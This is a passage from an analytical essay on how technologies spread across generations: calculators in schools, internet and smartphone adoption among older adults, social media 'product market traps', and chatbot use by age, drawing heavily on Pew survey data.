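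Calculator policy does not explain much of the difference between countries either. In a 1991 comparison, Switzerland and Korea did well and introduced calculators late, while England and the United States had liberal policies and low scores in number. France and the former Soviet Union also did well without banning calculators. England's number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were common in its schools, but they fell further between 1982 and 1987 as calculators spread. Calculators may therefore have done some harm, but the long-term evidence does not establish how much.

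### Limits on use, and a lasting compromise

England later tightened its rules on calculators. By 1997, examiners had withdrawn them from some papers. The national curriculum at first required five-year-olds to learn to use a calculator, but from 1999 it delayed this until age seven and restricted calculators to complicated sums, according to Tes' *Calculator training needed*. In 2012 the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced that tests for 11-year-olds would exclude calculators from 2014. Until then, one of the three papers had allowed them, according to Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests*. The BBC's *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* reports that a teachers' union leader called the ban "a retrograde step".

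The government's case, according to Wired-Gov (2012), a site that republishes official announcements, was that 98% of English ten-year-olds were allowed calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with an international average of 46%. However, pupils who were allowed calculators did not necessarily use them often. In the survey of 500 teachers of ten-year-olds that Tes describes, only 3% used calculators every day, and more than half used them at most two or three times a term.

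Truss, born in 1975, belonged to one of the first cohorts to grow up with calculators. Evidently, people who grow up with a device are not always willing to let the next cohort rely on it.

Under the arrangement that emerged, children learn basic arithmetic before they rely on a calculator, take some tests without one, and as adults use one as much as they like. This arrangement was already taking shape in the *Editor's Report on Calculator Questionnaire* (1977), in which most of the Alberta teachers would allow calculators in tests of problem solving but the editor worried about basic skills. One teacher told Sparrow and Swan that calculators were banned from tests of pupils' unaided ability but allowed in tests of understanding.

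Schools have disagreed about how strictly to require pupils to learn arithmetic before using a calculator. In 1990, about two-thirds of Missouri's primary teachers wanted pupils to master the basic number facts completely first, but in 1995, 57% of those in Western Australia disagreed with that condition. Since 2017, England's reformed mathematics GCSE, taken at 16, has had one paper without a calculator and two with one. The College Board allowed calculators on the SAT in 1994, added a section without them in 2016, and dropped that section when it moved the test onto computers in 2023 and 2024.

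There is also evidence for letting children use calculators before they have learned the basics. In an English project that began in 1986, children explored calculators from the age of six and did not learn the standard written methods. Their mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use. An Australian project with comparison groups got similar results. Its pupils used calculators no more than other children did but were better at choosing when to use them. Teachers in both projects had changed their whole way of teaching, and Foxman and Duffin warn that other schools could not be expected to get the same results without the same support.

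### How far the comparison reaches

A calculator does one narrow task and is almost never wrong. Most errors come from the person pressing the keys, and someone who knows that 23 tickets at £2.75 should cost a bit over £60 will notice if the display reads 632.5. Estimating takes seconds and requires much less skill than the full calculation, so a society can get worse at long division and still have plenty of people who can catch keying errors.

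AI systems write essays and suggest diagnoses, and they can make plausible errors that no rough estimate would expose. Judging such work takes much of the skill needed to do it. A compromise like the one over calculators would protect people's ability to oversee AI in these fields only if they kept a far larger share of the original skill.

It also rests on rough agreement about which skills are basic. Teachers in Western Australia accepted computers more readily than calculators, and 90% said that all primary pupils should use computers. Sparrow and Swan suspected that schools used computers mainly for typing stories and practice drills, which did not affect how sums were taught. Calculators met more resistance because they replaced something teachers could name, such as the times tables. Being able to name those skills also let teachers write tests that excluded calculators. Schools would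 find it much harder to list the basic skills in writing or judgement.

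## The internet and smartphones, 2000 to 2026

Schools could restrict calculators because they set the lessons and the tests, but nobody had that kind of control over whether adults went online. The spread of the internet is also better documented than that of the calculator, with American figures by age for almost every year since 2000. Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the spread came from adults starting to use the internet and how much from generational turnover.

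### The standard models of adoption

Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* supplied much of the vocabulary that researchers use to describe how new products and practices spread. Rogers sorted people into five categories by how early they adopt something new. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* gives the usual proportions as 2.5% innovators, 13.5% early adopters, 34% early majority, 34% late majority and 16% laggards. The total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain to adopt.

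Frank Bass turned this description into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven kinds of household goods. In its usual form it is:

rate of adoption = (1 − F) × (p + q × F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share who have not. The second bracket is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain this rate in *The Bass Model* as the sum of two parts. The coefficient of innovation, p, is a constant tendency to adopt, whatever other people do. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that tendency grows as others adopt, which *The Bass Model* attributes to word of mouth.

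*Tradition versus fashion in consumer choice* (Bentley and Ormerod, 2009) reports that p is typically about 0.01 or less for durable goods, while q runs from 0.1 to more than 0.5. With a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.4, non-users initially adopt at 1% a year. By the time half of the eventual users have joined, the rest are adopting at 21% a year. Adoption is fastest after nine years, and the share of eventual users who have joined passes 90% in the fifteenth year.

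Neither Bass's model nor Rogers's account includes births or deaths. According to Lilien and colleagues, Bass assumes that the number of potential users stays constant and that all of them eventually adopt. Rogers's laggards are likewise the last people to adopt, whereas in a real population some of them die first. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews dozens of later versions of the Bass model, including some that allow for price changes and one in which users can stop using the product.

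Bentley and Ormerod had to alter the model when they applied it to several generations of hill-walkers. The number of people finishing the Munros, a list of 284 Scottish hills, peaked at 247 in 1999 and then levelled off at about 200 a year. Under the ordinary model, it would have dwindled as the supply of potential finishers ran out. The fit improved once they let that supply grow by 2.8% a year, though the altered model still adds newcomers without removing anyone. They call an activity a tradition if new generations keep taking it up, and a fashion if it mostly affects a single generation.

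The omission matters when someone fits such a curve to the percentage of adults who are online. Turnover can raise that percentage even in a year when nobody goes online for the first time, and the fitted curve counts that rise as imitation. A smooth S-curve is therefore not evidence that people changed their habits.

### How over-65s came to be online

The polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2000 whether they use the internet. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Internet use by age*:

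| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 61% | 46% | 14% |
| 2005 | 83% | 79% | 66% | 28% |
| 2010 | 92% | 85% | 74% | 43% |
| 2015 | 97% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| 2021 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 75% |
| 2023 | 97% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| 2026 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

Internet use among people aged 65 and over rose by 49 points between 2000 and 2015, but the group's membership also changed over that time, through birthdays as well as deaths. In 2000, 46% of people aged 50 to 64 were online. By 2015, the surviving members of that cohort were 65 to 79 and had joined the older group, while the surviving members of the original older group were 80 or over.

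Suppose that three-quarters of the over-65s in 2015 came from the younger of these two cohorts, and that nobody in either had gone online or stopped since 2000. The figure for 2015 would then have been:

0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 14% = 38%

Turnover alone would thus have raised use from 14% to 38%, or 24 of the 49 percentage points. The other 25 come from older people going online, minus the smaller number who stopped. The weights are approximate, but the 38% would only fall to 36% if the younger cohort made up 70% of the group, or rise to 40% if it made up 80%.

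Selective survival is a bigger problem, because internet users in 2000 tended to be richer, better educated and younger than non-users in the same broad age group, and so were more likely to live another fifteen years. MediaPost's *Wired Seniors*, a summary of an early Pew report, puts use in 2000 at 43% for people aged 55 to 59, 34% for those aged 60 to 64 and 23% for those aged 65 to 69. The over-65s who survived to 2015 were disproportionately the younger ones, so more than 14% of them had probably been online in 2000. If the true starting figures for survivors were 50% and 20%, turnover would account for about 28 points and adoption for 21. A fair summary is that each accounts for about half, with perhaps slightly more due to turnover.

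*Age-Cohort Differences in Longitudinal Associations* (Raichur, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) supports the estimate of how much of the growth came from adoption. It used a long-running American survey that followed 15,703 people who were 51 or older in 2002. Internet use in the sample rose from 30% that year to 53% in 2016. No younger people could join the sample, so the increase must have come from late adoption, apart from any part due to non-users dying or leaving the study sooner than users.

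*Older Americans and the Internet* (Pew Research Center, 2004) anticipated the turnover half, predicting that users in their fifties were "unlikely to give up their wired ways" when they retired. The adoption half was harder to foresee, because so many older people had ruled it out. *Who's Not Online* (Lenhart, 2000) reported that 74% of the over-50s who were offline did not plan to get access. Yet everyone over 65 in 2015 had been at least 50 in 2000. On the estimate above, 62% of these survivors had been offline in 2000 and 37% still were in 2015, so about four in ten of the non-users had gone online, when at most 26% of non-users their age had expected to. The survivors were younger than the average non-user over 50 and probably more willing from the start, so the comparison somewhat overstates how many changed their minds, but some people who had said no must have gone online.

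Lenhart suggested that internet use might become as common as telephones, which 94% of Americans had, "perhaps in a generation". The forecast was roughly right. Internet use had passed 94% in every age group under 65 by 2021, and was 89% among over-65s in 2026. Many of the refusers eventually went online, though a reader in 2000 might easily have taken the forecast to mean that they would have to die first.

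The years after 2015 are harder to split because Pew changed how it collected answers. It surveyed people by phone until 2021, by web and post in 2023, and by web, post and phone from 2024. Half of the 26-point rise among over-65s since 2015 falls between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, when the figure jumped from 75% to 88%. Some of that jump may be real, and bringing back the phone option in 2024 did not lower the figure. But the series does not show how much of the jump is due to the new method. The estimate for 2000 to 2015 is more reliable because every survey in it was by phone.

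### Younger adults and smartphones

Among younger Americans, internet use grew far more through individual adoption than through generational turnover. Of those who were 18 to 29 in 2000, 70% were online that year. By 2015, when they were 33 to 44, about 95% were. Among those who were 30 to 49 in 2000, the share rose from 61% to about 85% over the same period. Few people die between those ages, so nearly all of the rise within both cohorts came from people who went online after 2000.

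Turnover explains a little more of the increase within an age group than within a cohort. Internet use among 30- to 49-year-olds rose from 61% in 2000 to 95% in 2015. If nobody had started using the internet after 2000, the figure would still have risen to about 68%, as people who had been in their teens and twenties moved into the group (assuming that 15- to 17-year-olds in 2000 used the internet as much as people slightly older). Adoption accounts for the other 27 of the 34 points.

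The 18- to 29-year-olds of 2015 do not fit either calculation. They were 3 to 14 in 2000, so all of them were too young for the first survey. The decomposition formula therefore counts their 97% internet use as turnover, even though most of them started using the internet at about the same time as their parents. When everyone first encounters a technology within the same few years, turnover measured this way includes much ordinary adoption by people who were too young to be surveyed at the start.

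Smartphones spread even faster. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 35% of adults owned one in May 2011, 85% in early 2021 and 91% in 2026. Ownership rose 50 points in just under ten years between the first two dates. If 2% of adults were replaced each year, as in the hypothetical town, turnover could account for at most 20 of those points, and only if everyone who died lacked a smartphone and everyone who came of age had one. At least 30 points would have come from people who were already adults in 2011 and later bought a smartphone.

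The age gap has narrowed but not closed. In 2026, 97% of adults under 50 and 79% of those aged 65 and over owned a smartphone, and another 14% of the older group had a simpler mobile phone. Both Pew series measure use or ownership, not dependence. Pew also publishes a figure for "smartphone dependency", which was 16% in 2026, but it defines this as owning a smartphone without having broadband at home. Pew does not ask whether people could find their way or remember an appointment without the phone.

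### Older people who start and stop

More people start or stop using the internet than the net figures show. König and Seifert (2020), in *From Online to Offline and Vice Versa*, analysed interviews with 34,149 people aged 50 and over in thirteen European countries, all of whom were interviewed in both 2013 and 2015. The share who had used the internet in the previous week rose only from 51% to 53%, but 6% of the sample went from using it to not using it, which means about 8% went the other way.

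People were more likely to start or stop using the internet when something else in their lives changed, such as their income, job, health, home or partner. Some people probably stopped only temporarily. Someone who was in hospital or on holiday in the week before the second interview would count as having stopped, and with only two interviews König and Seifert could not tell who later started again. Kiley and Vaisey insisted on three interviews for this reason.

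The people who stop using the internet have also changed. In 2000, Lenhart found that 13% of American non-users had once been online, and that younger people were the most likely to have dropped out. The most common reason was no longer having a computer, followed by changing jobs. Pew Research Center's *A new sense of the shifting Internet population* later put the share at 17% and attributed it mostly to technical problems such as broken machines. Cheaper equipment could bring these people back online. For the older Europeans in König and Seifert's study, however, the cause could be declining health, which is harder to reverse. In Britain, Digital Communities Wales' *Digital Age* (2018) cites an estimate that 684,000 people over 55 had stopped using the internet and 4.2 million had never used it.

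*Digital inclusion in later life* (Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall, 2018) followed people in England aged 50 and over through six rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2012. Frequent internet use grew fastest in the younger cohorts. In the older ones it rose at first and then began to fall, and poor health strongly influenced the decline. Ageing therefore works against the rise in use that generational turnover brings. A cohort that is almost entirely online at 65 may not still be at 85, which could be one reason why the American figure for over-65s has stayed around 90% since 2024.

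*Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults* (Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues, 2025) used a later round of the same English survey, with 6,373 people interviewed between 2021 and 2023. Only 1.7% of those aged 50 to 64 never used the internet, compared with 7.5% at 65 to 79 and 32.3% at 80 and over. Sex, wealth, education, employment, marriage, mobility, illness and cognitive ability together accounted for about 16% of the gap.

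Birth cohort plausibly explains much of the rest. The over-80s in this survey had reached 60 by about 2002, so many of them retired before their jobs would have required them to go online. Most people aged 65 to 79 were still of working age then. However, one round of interviews cannot separate the effect of being born earlier from that of being over 80, and the survey measured health and cognition fairly crudely.

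Evidence from China suggests a smaller role for cohort. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, combined three national surveys of people aged 45 and over, conducted between 2010 and 2022. In all three, non-use rose with age but fell over time at every age, and it fell faster in the later years. Differences between cohorts were less consistent across the surveys.

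Zhang and Ma acknowledge that their main statistical model can artificially flatten a cohort trend. They therefore added an analysis of the kind that Fosse and Winship recommend, based on openly stated assumptions. In this analysis, people born later were less likely to be offline, but that was also one of its assumptions, so the result is not independent evidence.

One cohort finding does not depend on that assumption, because it concerns a departure from the trend across cohorts rather than the trend itself. People born in the early to mid-1950s were more likely to be offline than those born just before or just after them. Zhang and Ma point to the famine and the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted this cohort's childhood and then its schooling between the ages of 16 and 20. Events in their formative years apparently still affected whether they used a technology that appeared decades later.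 The finding also means that people born later were not always more likely to use the internet.

### When staying offline stops being practical

CBS News (2000) published an interview with Brent McCumber, a 35-year-old insurance agent in Michigan who stayed offline because he would rather spend the time with his small children. He expected to go online anyway, without being convinced that he should, because "eventually it will come to a point we'll have to have it".

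Once most customers bank online, a bank saves money by closing branches. Customers who preferred the branch then have to travel further, pay more, ask a relative or use the website. Some choose the website, which leaves fewer people using the remaining branches and strengthens the case for closing those too. Deaths have the same effect, because the customers who never went online are mostly old. Turnover can thus push the surviving customers to go online, and dividing the change into separate amounts for turnover and individual adoption misses this effect.

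The Bass model also does not separate persuasion from the loss of alternatives. Its coefficient q captures any tendency for non-users to adopt because others have. Lilien and colleagues interpret it as favourable word of mouth, but a neighbour's recommendation and the closure of the last local branch would have the same effect on the curve. The technology also changes while people are deciding whether to adopt it. An Open University course text reports the criticism that Rogers reduced diffusion to simple choices about a fairly unchanging product. Declining the internet in 2000 meant going without email and websites, but by the 2020s it could mean having trouble seeing a doctor.

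According to Age UK (2021), a charity for older people, earlier research in Britain had found that people who were offline generally managed, and accepted that some things would take longer or cost more. But by 2021 more shops and services were refusing cash, and more doctors were seeing patients online. In Germany, internet access among people aged 40 to 85 rose from 29% in 2002 to 74% in 2014. Huxhold, Hees and Webster (2020) warn in *Towards bridging the grey digital divide* that moving private and public services online puts those without access at risk of exclusion. China went furthest, and Zhang and Ma connect the fall in non-use there with mobile payments and with the health codes that the authorities introduced during the pandemic.

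None of this establishes how many people went online because they had to. The pandemic should have been a strong test, but *Changes in Internet use patterns among older adults in England* found no significant rise in daily use among the same individuals between 2018–2019 and the summer of 2020. That counts against a sudden wave of forced adoption, but it does not rule out a slower one, or one among people who go online only once a month to order a prescription and so would not be counted as daily users. In the United States, use among 50- to 64-year-olds rose from 88% to 96% between 2019 and 2021, but by only two points among over-65s.

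Many people also stay offline despite the disadvantages. Campus Technology's *Who Doesn't Use the Internet* (2013) reports a Pew survey in which 92% of American non-users were not interested in going online, compared with 57% in Lenhart's survey. The two questions differed slightly, but the increase probably occurred because interested people had gone online and left the group, rather than because non-users had become more opposed. Some non-users rely on someone else, and 23% of those in 2013 lived with a person who had internet access. Centre for Ageing Better (2018), a British charity, cites a survey in which 74% of over-65s answered "nothing" when asked what would prompt them to go online. A summary of the charity's research in Housing LIN's *The digital age* adds that some older people are content to get services offline or through relatives, while others will find essential services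 increasingly hard to reach.

Some people use the internet regularly but distrust it, so a count of users would include people who don't fully accept it. Knowles and colleagues found that among people aged 80 and over in the English survey who used the internet at least monthly, 25% gave distrust as a reason for not using it more, and 43% said their skills were not good enough. Among regular users aged 50 to 64, the figures were 12% and 13%.

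People can become dependent in this way without losing a skill or failing to learn one. A retired bookkeeper may still know how to write a cheque and read a paper statement, but she can't use those skills if the shop refuses cheques and the bank has stopped sending statements. Whatever she thinks of the internet, she depends on it because other people have removed the alternative, and someone who has banked online since the age of 18 depends on it for the same reason. AI could create the same situation if a clinic replaced its receptionists with an AI system. Patients who objected would still know how to describe their symptoms to a receptionist, but they would no longer have one to talk to.

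## Social media and the people who grew up with it

Older people who dislike online banking can remember managing without it, but few people in their twenties can remember being a teenager without social media. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 71% of American teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15, and most of them are now in their mid to late twenties. If growing up with a technology made people approve of it, they should be among the strongest defenders of social media.

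### Use by age

Young adults use most platforms far more than older people do. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report a Pew survey of 5,022 adults in which 80% of those under 30 used Instagram, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. A second survey, of 5,123 adults, asked who used four platforms every day:

| Age | YouTube | Facebook | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
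| 18–29 | 66% | 49% | 47% | 18% |
| 30–49 | 54% | 58% | 28% | 10% |
| 50–64 | 45% | 54% | 17% | 9% |
| 65 and over | 27% | 45% | 5% | 4% |

Social media use varies much less by political party than by age. In Pew's 2026 survey, which Bishop summarised in a fact sheet, 42% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans used TikTok.

Teenagers use these platforms even more than young adults do, except for Facebook. Faverio and Sidoti report on a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Every day, 76% used YouTube, 61% used TikTok and 55% used Instagram, and 36% said they were on at least one platform "almost constantly". Only 31% still used Facebook at all.

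### What teenagers and young adults think of it

Teenagers have become more critical of social media but continue to use it. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) reports a survey of 1,391 teenagers in autumn 2024. In it, 48% said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022, while the share who called the effect mostly positive fell from 24% to 11%. The share who said they spent too much time on social media rose from 36% to 45%.

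An age group this narrow turns over quickly, with two of its five birth years replaced every two years. But if the share giving the negative answer had stayed at the 2022 figure of 32% among teenagers who were in the group on both dates, it would have had to be 72% among the 13- and 14-year-olds who joined for the total to reach 48%. Much of the change therefore probably came from teenagers who had viewed social media more favorably two years earlier.

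They were much less critical of social media's effect on themselves. Only 14% called it mostly negative (up from 9%), while 28% called it mostly positive and 58% neither. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 48% unless the harm to a minority is severe. Teenagers may be repeating what adults say about their generation, or they may notice harm more easily in other people. Asked about particular effects, 45% said social media hurt their sleep and 40% their productivity, but 74% said it made them feel more connected to their friends. Many seem to recognise harms to themselves and still consider the overall effect roughly neutral.

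Pew's next survey had milder results. In *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026) asked teenagers about each platform separately. About seven in ten users of each platform called their experience mostly positive, 3% called it mostly negative, and most said the platform neither helped nor hurt their mental health. So it would be wrong to say that teenagers in general regret social media.

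Young adults seem to regret social media more. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which nearly half of young adults wished several widely used platforms had never been invented. Whether people wish this is a different question from whether they enjoy using the platforms, since someone can enjoy an evening on TikTok and still think life would be better if nobody had it.

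### What it would take to leave

Economists usually infer that people benefit from a product if they would have to be paid to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this inference for social media in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each user to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks.

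In the first, the student would deactivate her account while everyone else at her university kept theirs. She chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for a sum of money, which rose or fell with her answers until the researchers knew her price to within $20. A computer then generated an offer, and if her price was no higher, she could be picked to deactivate her account for that amount. Her answers did not set the payment, so exaggerating her price could not raise it and might lose her a deal she would have liked.

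In the second situation, the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate their accounts in return for payment. In the third, she would decide for everyone, including herself. If she wanted all the accounts deactivated, the researchers offered her money to keep them active. A student who turned down $40 was in effect paying $40 to have everyone's account deactivated.

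The 2026 brief gives these averages for people who used each platform:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other students are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows can both be true of one person because they compare her present life with different alternatives. Take a student whose prices match the TikTok averages, and count her wellbeing on a campus without TikTok as zero:

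using TikTok while others use it = −$24

being the only one without it = −$24 − $55 = −$79

Quitting by herself would take her from −$24 to −$79, so someone would have to pay her $55 to do it. If everyone quit, she would go from −$24 to zero, so she would pay $24 for that. She keeps the app because being left out is worse than using it, even though she would be better off if it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

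About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave, but many other users valued the platform for its own sake. Among students who did not use the platforms, 83% would have paid something to have TikTok switched off on campus and 56% would have done so for Instagram, which suggests that other people's use bothers those who stay away.

The researchers also asked users who wanted to live without a platform why they stayed on it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. In the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, about a third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. An addicted user might struggle to stop even if all her friends left, so the trap explains Instagram use better than TikTok use.

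The middle row of the table shows that the average user would still want $39 to stay off TikTok even if most of her fellow students were off it. If a campus agreed to quit without payment, many students would therefore be tempted to go back, and the agreement could collapse. The rest of the world would still be using TikTok, and the draft suggests that some students might enjoy being among the few on campus with access to it.

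### How far to trust the prices

Nobody had ever offered these students the power to switch off an app for a whole campus, and people can be bad at pricing things they have never bought. The third situation was also unlikely, because the researchers would carry out a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Students who thought that would never happen could make a gesture against TikTok at no cost.

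Students first practised on an imaginary offer to give up a ride-sharing app, and 88% passed a question on how the payments worked. They could redo their answers if the resulting price looked wrong. The main analysis left out those who still disagreed with the price after a second try, but including them did not change the main result. On average, students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of the mass deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it likelier placed a lower value on Instagram's existence. One would expect the opposite if students had given low values only as a gesture, believing the deactivation would not happen.

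The comparison with navigation apps such as Google Maps is the most convincing check. Students answered almost identical questions about these apps, but on average they wanted to keep them, for themselves and for everyone else. Only 5% said they would rather live in a world without them, compared with 58% for Instagram. A general dislike of technology companies, or an oddity in how the questions were worded, should have affected the answers about maps as well.

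Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Many of those who declined cited privacy, but others did not want to be off the platform while their friends were still on it, so the sample probably lacks some of the most attached users. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The share of TikTok users who wanted to be rid of it also depended on the question. It was 60% when they chose with money at stake and 33% when they were asked whether they would prefer a world without it. A month's break for the whole campus may appeal to people who would not want TikTok gone for good.

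Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media. The experiment is good evidence that the trap exists among American students, but the exact prices and percentages are less certain. Older adults may also care less about missing out.

### Age limits

A law can remove many people from a platform at once, which no individual user can do. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025, but according to EMARKETER's *Parents lead the push to keep kids off social media*, roughly 70% of the teenagers covered still had access months later. Some disguised their location, and others used an adult's login.

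A ban that many teenagers evade could be worse than no ban for those who obey it, because they lose their accounts while most of their friends keep theirs. But many of those teenagers had accounts before the law took effect. Children who were nine or ten at the time had less to give up, so whether they join at 13 will be a better test of the law, though that will take several years to find out.

*Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, Canada and the United Kingdom had set or were considering a minimum age of 16 for social media, and California legislators were considering one too. France and the Netherlands had expressed support for further restrictions on minors. By late 2025, nine American states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, though some only required a parent's permission or limited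 what the platforms could show.

Gottfried and Anderson asked 9,750 American adults about a social media ban for under-16s and about milder measures. Overall, 56% supported a ban and 21% opposed it.

| Age | Support a ban under 16 | Oppose it | Support limits on minors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 52% | 26% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 63% | 19% | 78% |
| 50–64 | 57% | 20% | 84% |
| 65 and over | 49% | 19% | 81% |

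Adults under 30, who know best what it is like to be a teenager on social media, favour a ban by two to one. They are also the age group most likely to oppose one and least likely to support time limits, so growing up with social media may have made them slightly more accepting of it. Support for a ban is lowest among the over-65s, but only because nearly a third of them took no side.

Support for a ban peaks between the ages of 30 and 49, probably because many people of that age are bringing up children. Among parents of under-18s, 65% want a ban, compared with 52% of other adults. If parenthood makes people stricter, today's twenty-somethings may come to favour a ban more strongly as they have children, which would be an effect of age rather than birth cohort.

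Support for time limits rose from 69% to 78% between 2023 and 2026. Generational turnover should have lowered support slightly, because the youngest adults favor such limits less than the oldest do, so adults must have changed their minds. Opinion has moved the same way elsewhere. The Miami Herald's *Should kids use social media?* reports an Ipsos poll in 30 countries in which an average of 71% wanted to keep children of 14 and under off social media, up six points from 2024.

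Wanting limits for children shows weaker disapproval than wanting to be rid of an app oneself, since most adults wouldn't have to give up anything. Still, these answers and the experiment both count against the idea that familiarity leads to approval.

### Why people who disapprove stay

A student who quits Instagram alone may stop hearing about parties and club meetings. She depends on it because her friends use it, much as a bank's customers depend on its website once the bank has closed its branches. But no single institution decided that her friends would use Instagram, so she has nobody to ask to reverse the change.

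The platforms have a reason to keep it this way. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can attract users by making life worse for people who stay away. Their examples are TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full discussions from anyone without an account.

An entire cohort can therefore wish a technology did not exist and keep depending on it, without being confused or weak-willed. The same could happen with AI wherever people are judged against one another. A student who would prefer that nobody used a chatbot to draft essays may use one anyway if her classmates do and the best essays get the best marks.

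Generational turnover can weaken this kind of hold, because newcomers have less to lose. A 13-year-old opening a first account has no circle of friends on Facebook to leave behind, and can go where classmates already are. This may be how Facebook lost most of its teenagers while 80% of Americans aged 30 to 49 continued to use it. But the teenagers who skipped Facebook mostly joined Instagram and TikTok, and leaving those would also mean leaving their friends behind.

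## Chatbots, 2022 to 2026: use and approval by age

Most of the Americans who grew up with social media had finished school by the time chatbots arrived. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2026, about half of American adults were using a chatbot, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 adults reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

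The youngest adults in that survey were 14 or 15 when ChatGPT came out. The oldest in the under-30 group were about 26, at or past the end of their formative years. Differences between young and old in 2026 may therefore come as much from the views people already held when they first encountered chatbots as from any effect chatbots had on them in their youth.

### Who uses chatbots

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Have heard a lot about them, 2026 |
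|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 52% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 20% |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | 24% | 44% |

Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard at least a little about them. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might count as a user in the first survey but not in the second, so current use may have risen by more than 16 points. Asking a wider group in 2026 could have made the rise look larger than it was, though probably only slightly, since few people use a chatbot without having heard of any.

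Generational turnover can explain very little of the rise. Deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace roughly 1.5% of American adults a year, or 3% in two years. Suppose the people who died used chatbots at the 2024 rate for over-65s, and the people who came of age used them at the 2024 rate for under-30s. Turnover would then have added:

0.03 × (55% − 12%) = 1.3 points

The decomposition formula uses new adults' rate of chatbot use in the second survey, 66%, which puts turnover's contribution at 1.6 points. Even if 2% of adults were replaced each year, the faster rate in the hypothetical town, it would be only 2.2 points. At least 13 of the 16 points, and probably more than 14, came from people who were already adults in 2024 and started using chatbots afterwards.

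Birthdays also explain little of the rise within each age group. Two of the 20 birth years in the group aged 30 to 49 changed between the surveys. If those who joined the group used chatbots at the rate of the under-30s, and those who left used them at the rate of the 50- to 64-year-olds, birthdays would account for 3 points of the group's 20-point rise. People who had recently turned 65 made up about an eighth of the over-65s in 2026, enough to explain perhaps 2 points of that group's 11-point rise.

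Older Americans took up chatbots faster than they had taken up the internet. The share of over-65s who were online rose from 14% to 28% between 2000 and 2005, while the share who used chatbots rose from 12% to 23% in two years. The comparison favors chatbots, because an older person in 2024 usually already had a phone or computer and could try ChatGPT for free, whereas going online in 2000 often meant buying a computer and learning to use it.

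People in their thirties and forties have almost caught up with the under-30s in chatbot use, and slightly more of them use chatbots every day. Work is a likely reason. Among people with jobs, 43% of those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 41% of those under 30 and 18% of those 65 and over. But the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 points in both 2024 and 2026, so generational turnover could still raise overall use considerably even if adults stop adopting chatbots.

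Young adults differ from older adults more in what they confide to a chatbot than in how often they use one. One in five under-30s has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of people aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. People who use ChatGPT every day can delegate different things to it. A 45-year-old might use it for spreadsheets, while a student might ask it what to do about a friendship.

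Some people use AI without having decided to. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. Among over-65s, 38% say they read these summaries and another 14% are not sure whether they do, while 23% use chatbots. Like the bank that closes its branches, the search company has changed a service people already used, although they can still scroll past the summary.

### What people expect AI to do

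Pew also asked respondents how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. Between 23% and 32%, depending on the group and question, expected equal good and bad effects.

| Age | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Self: negative | Self: positive | Self: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% | 30% | 26% | 17% |
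| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 17% | 29% |

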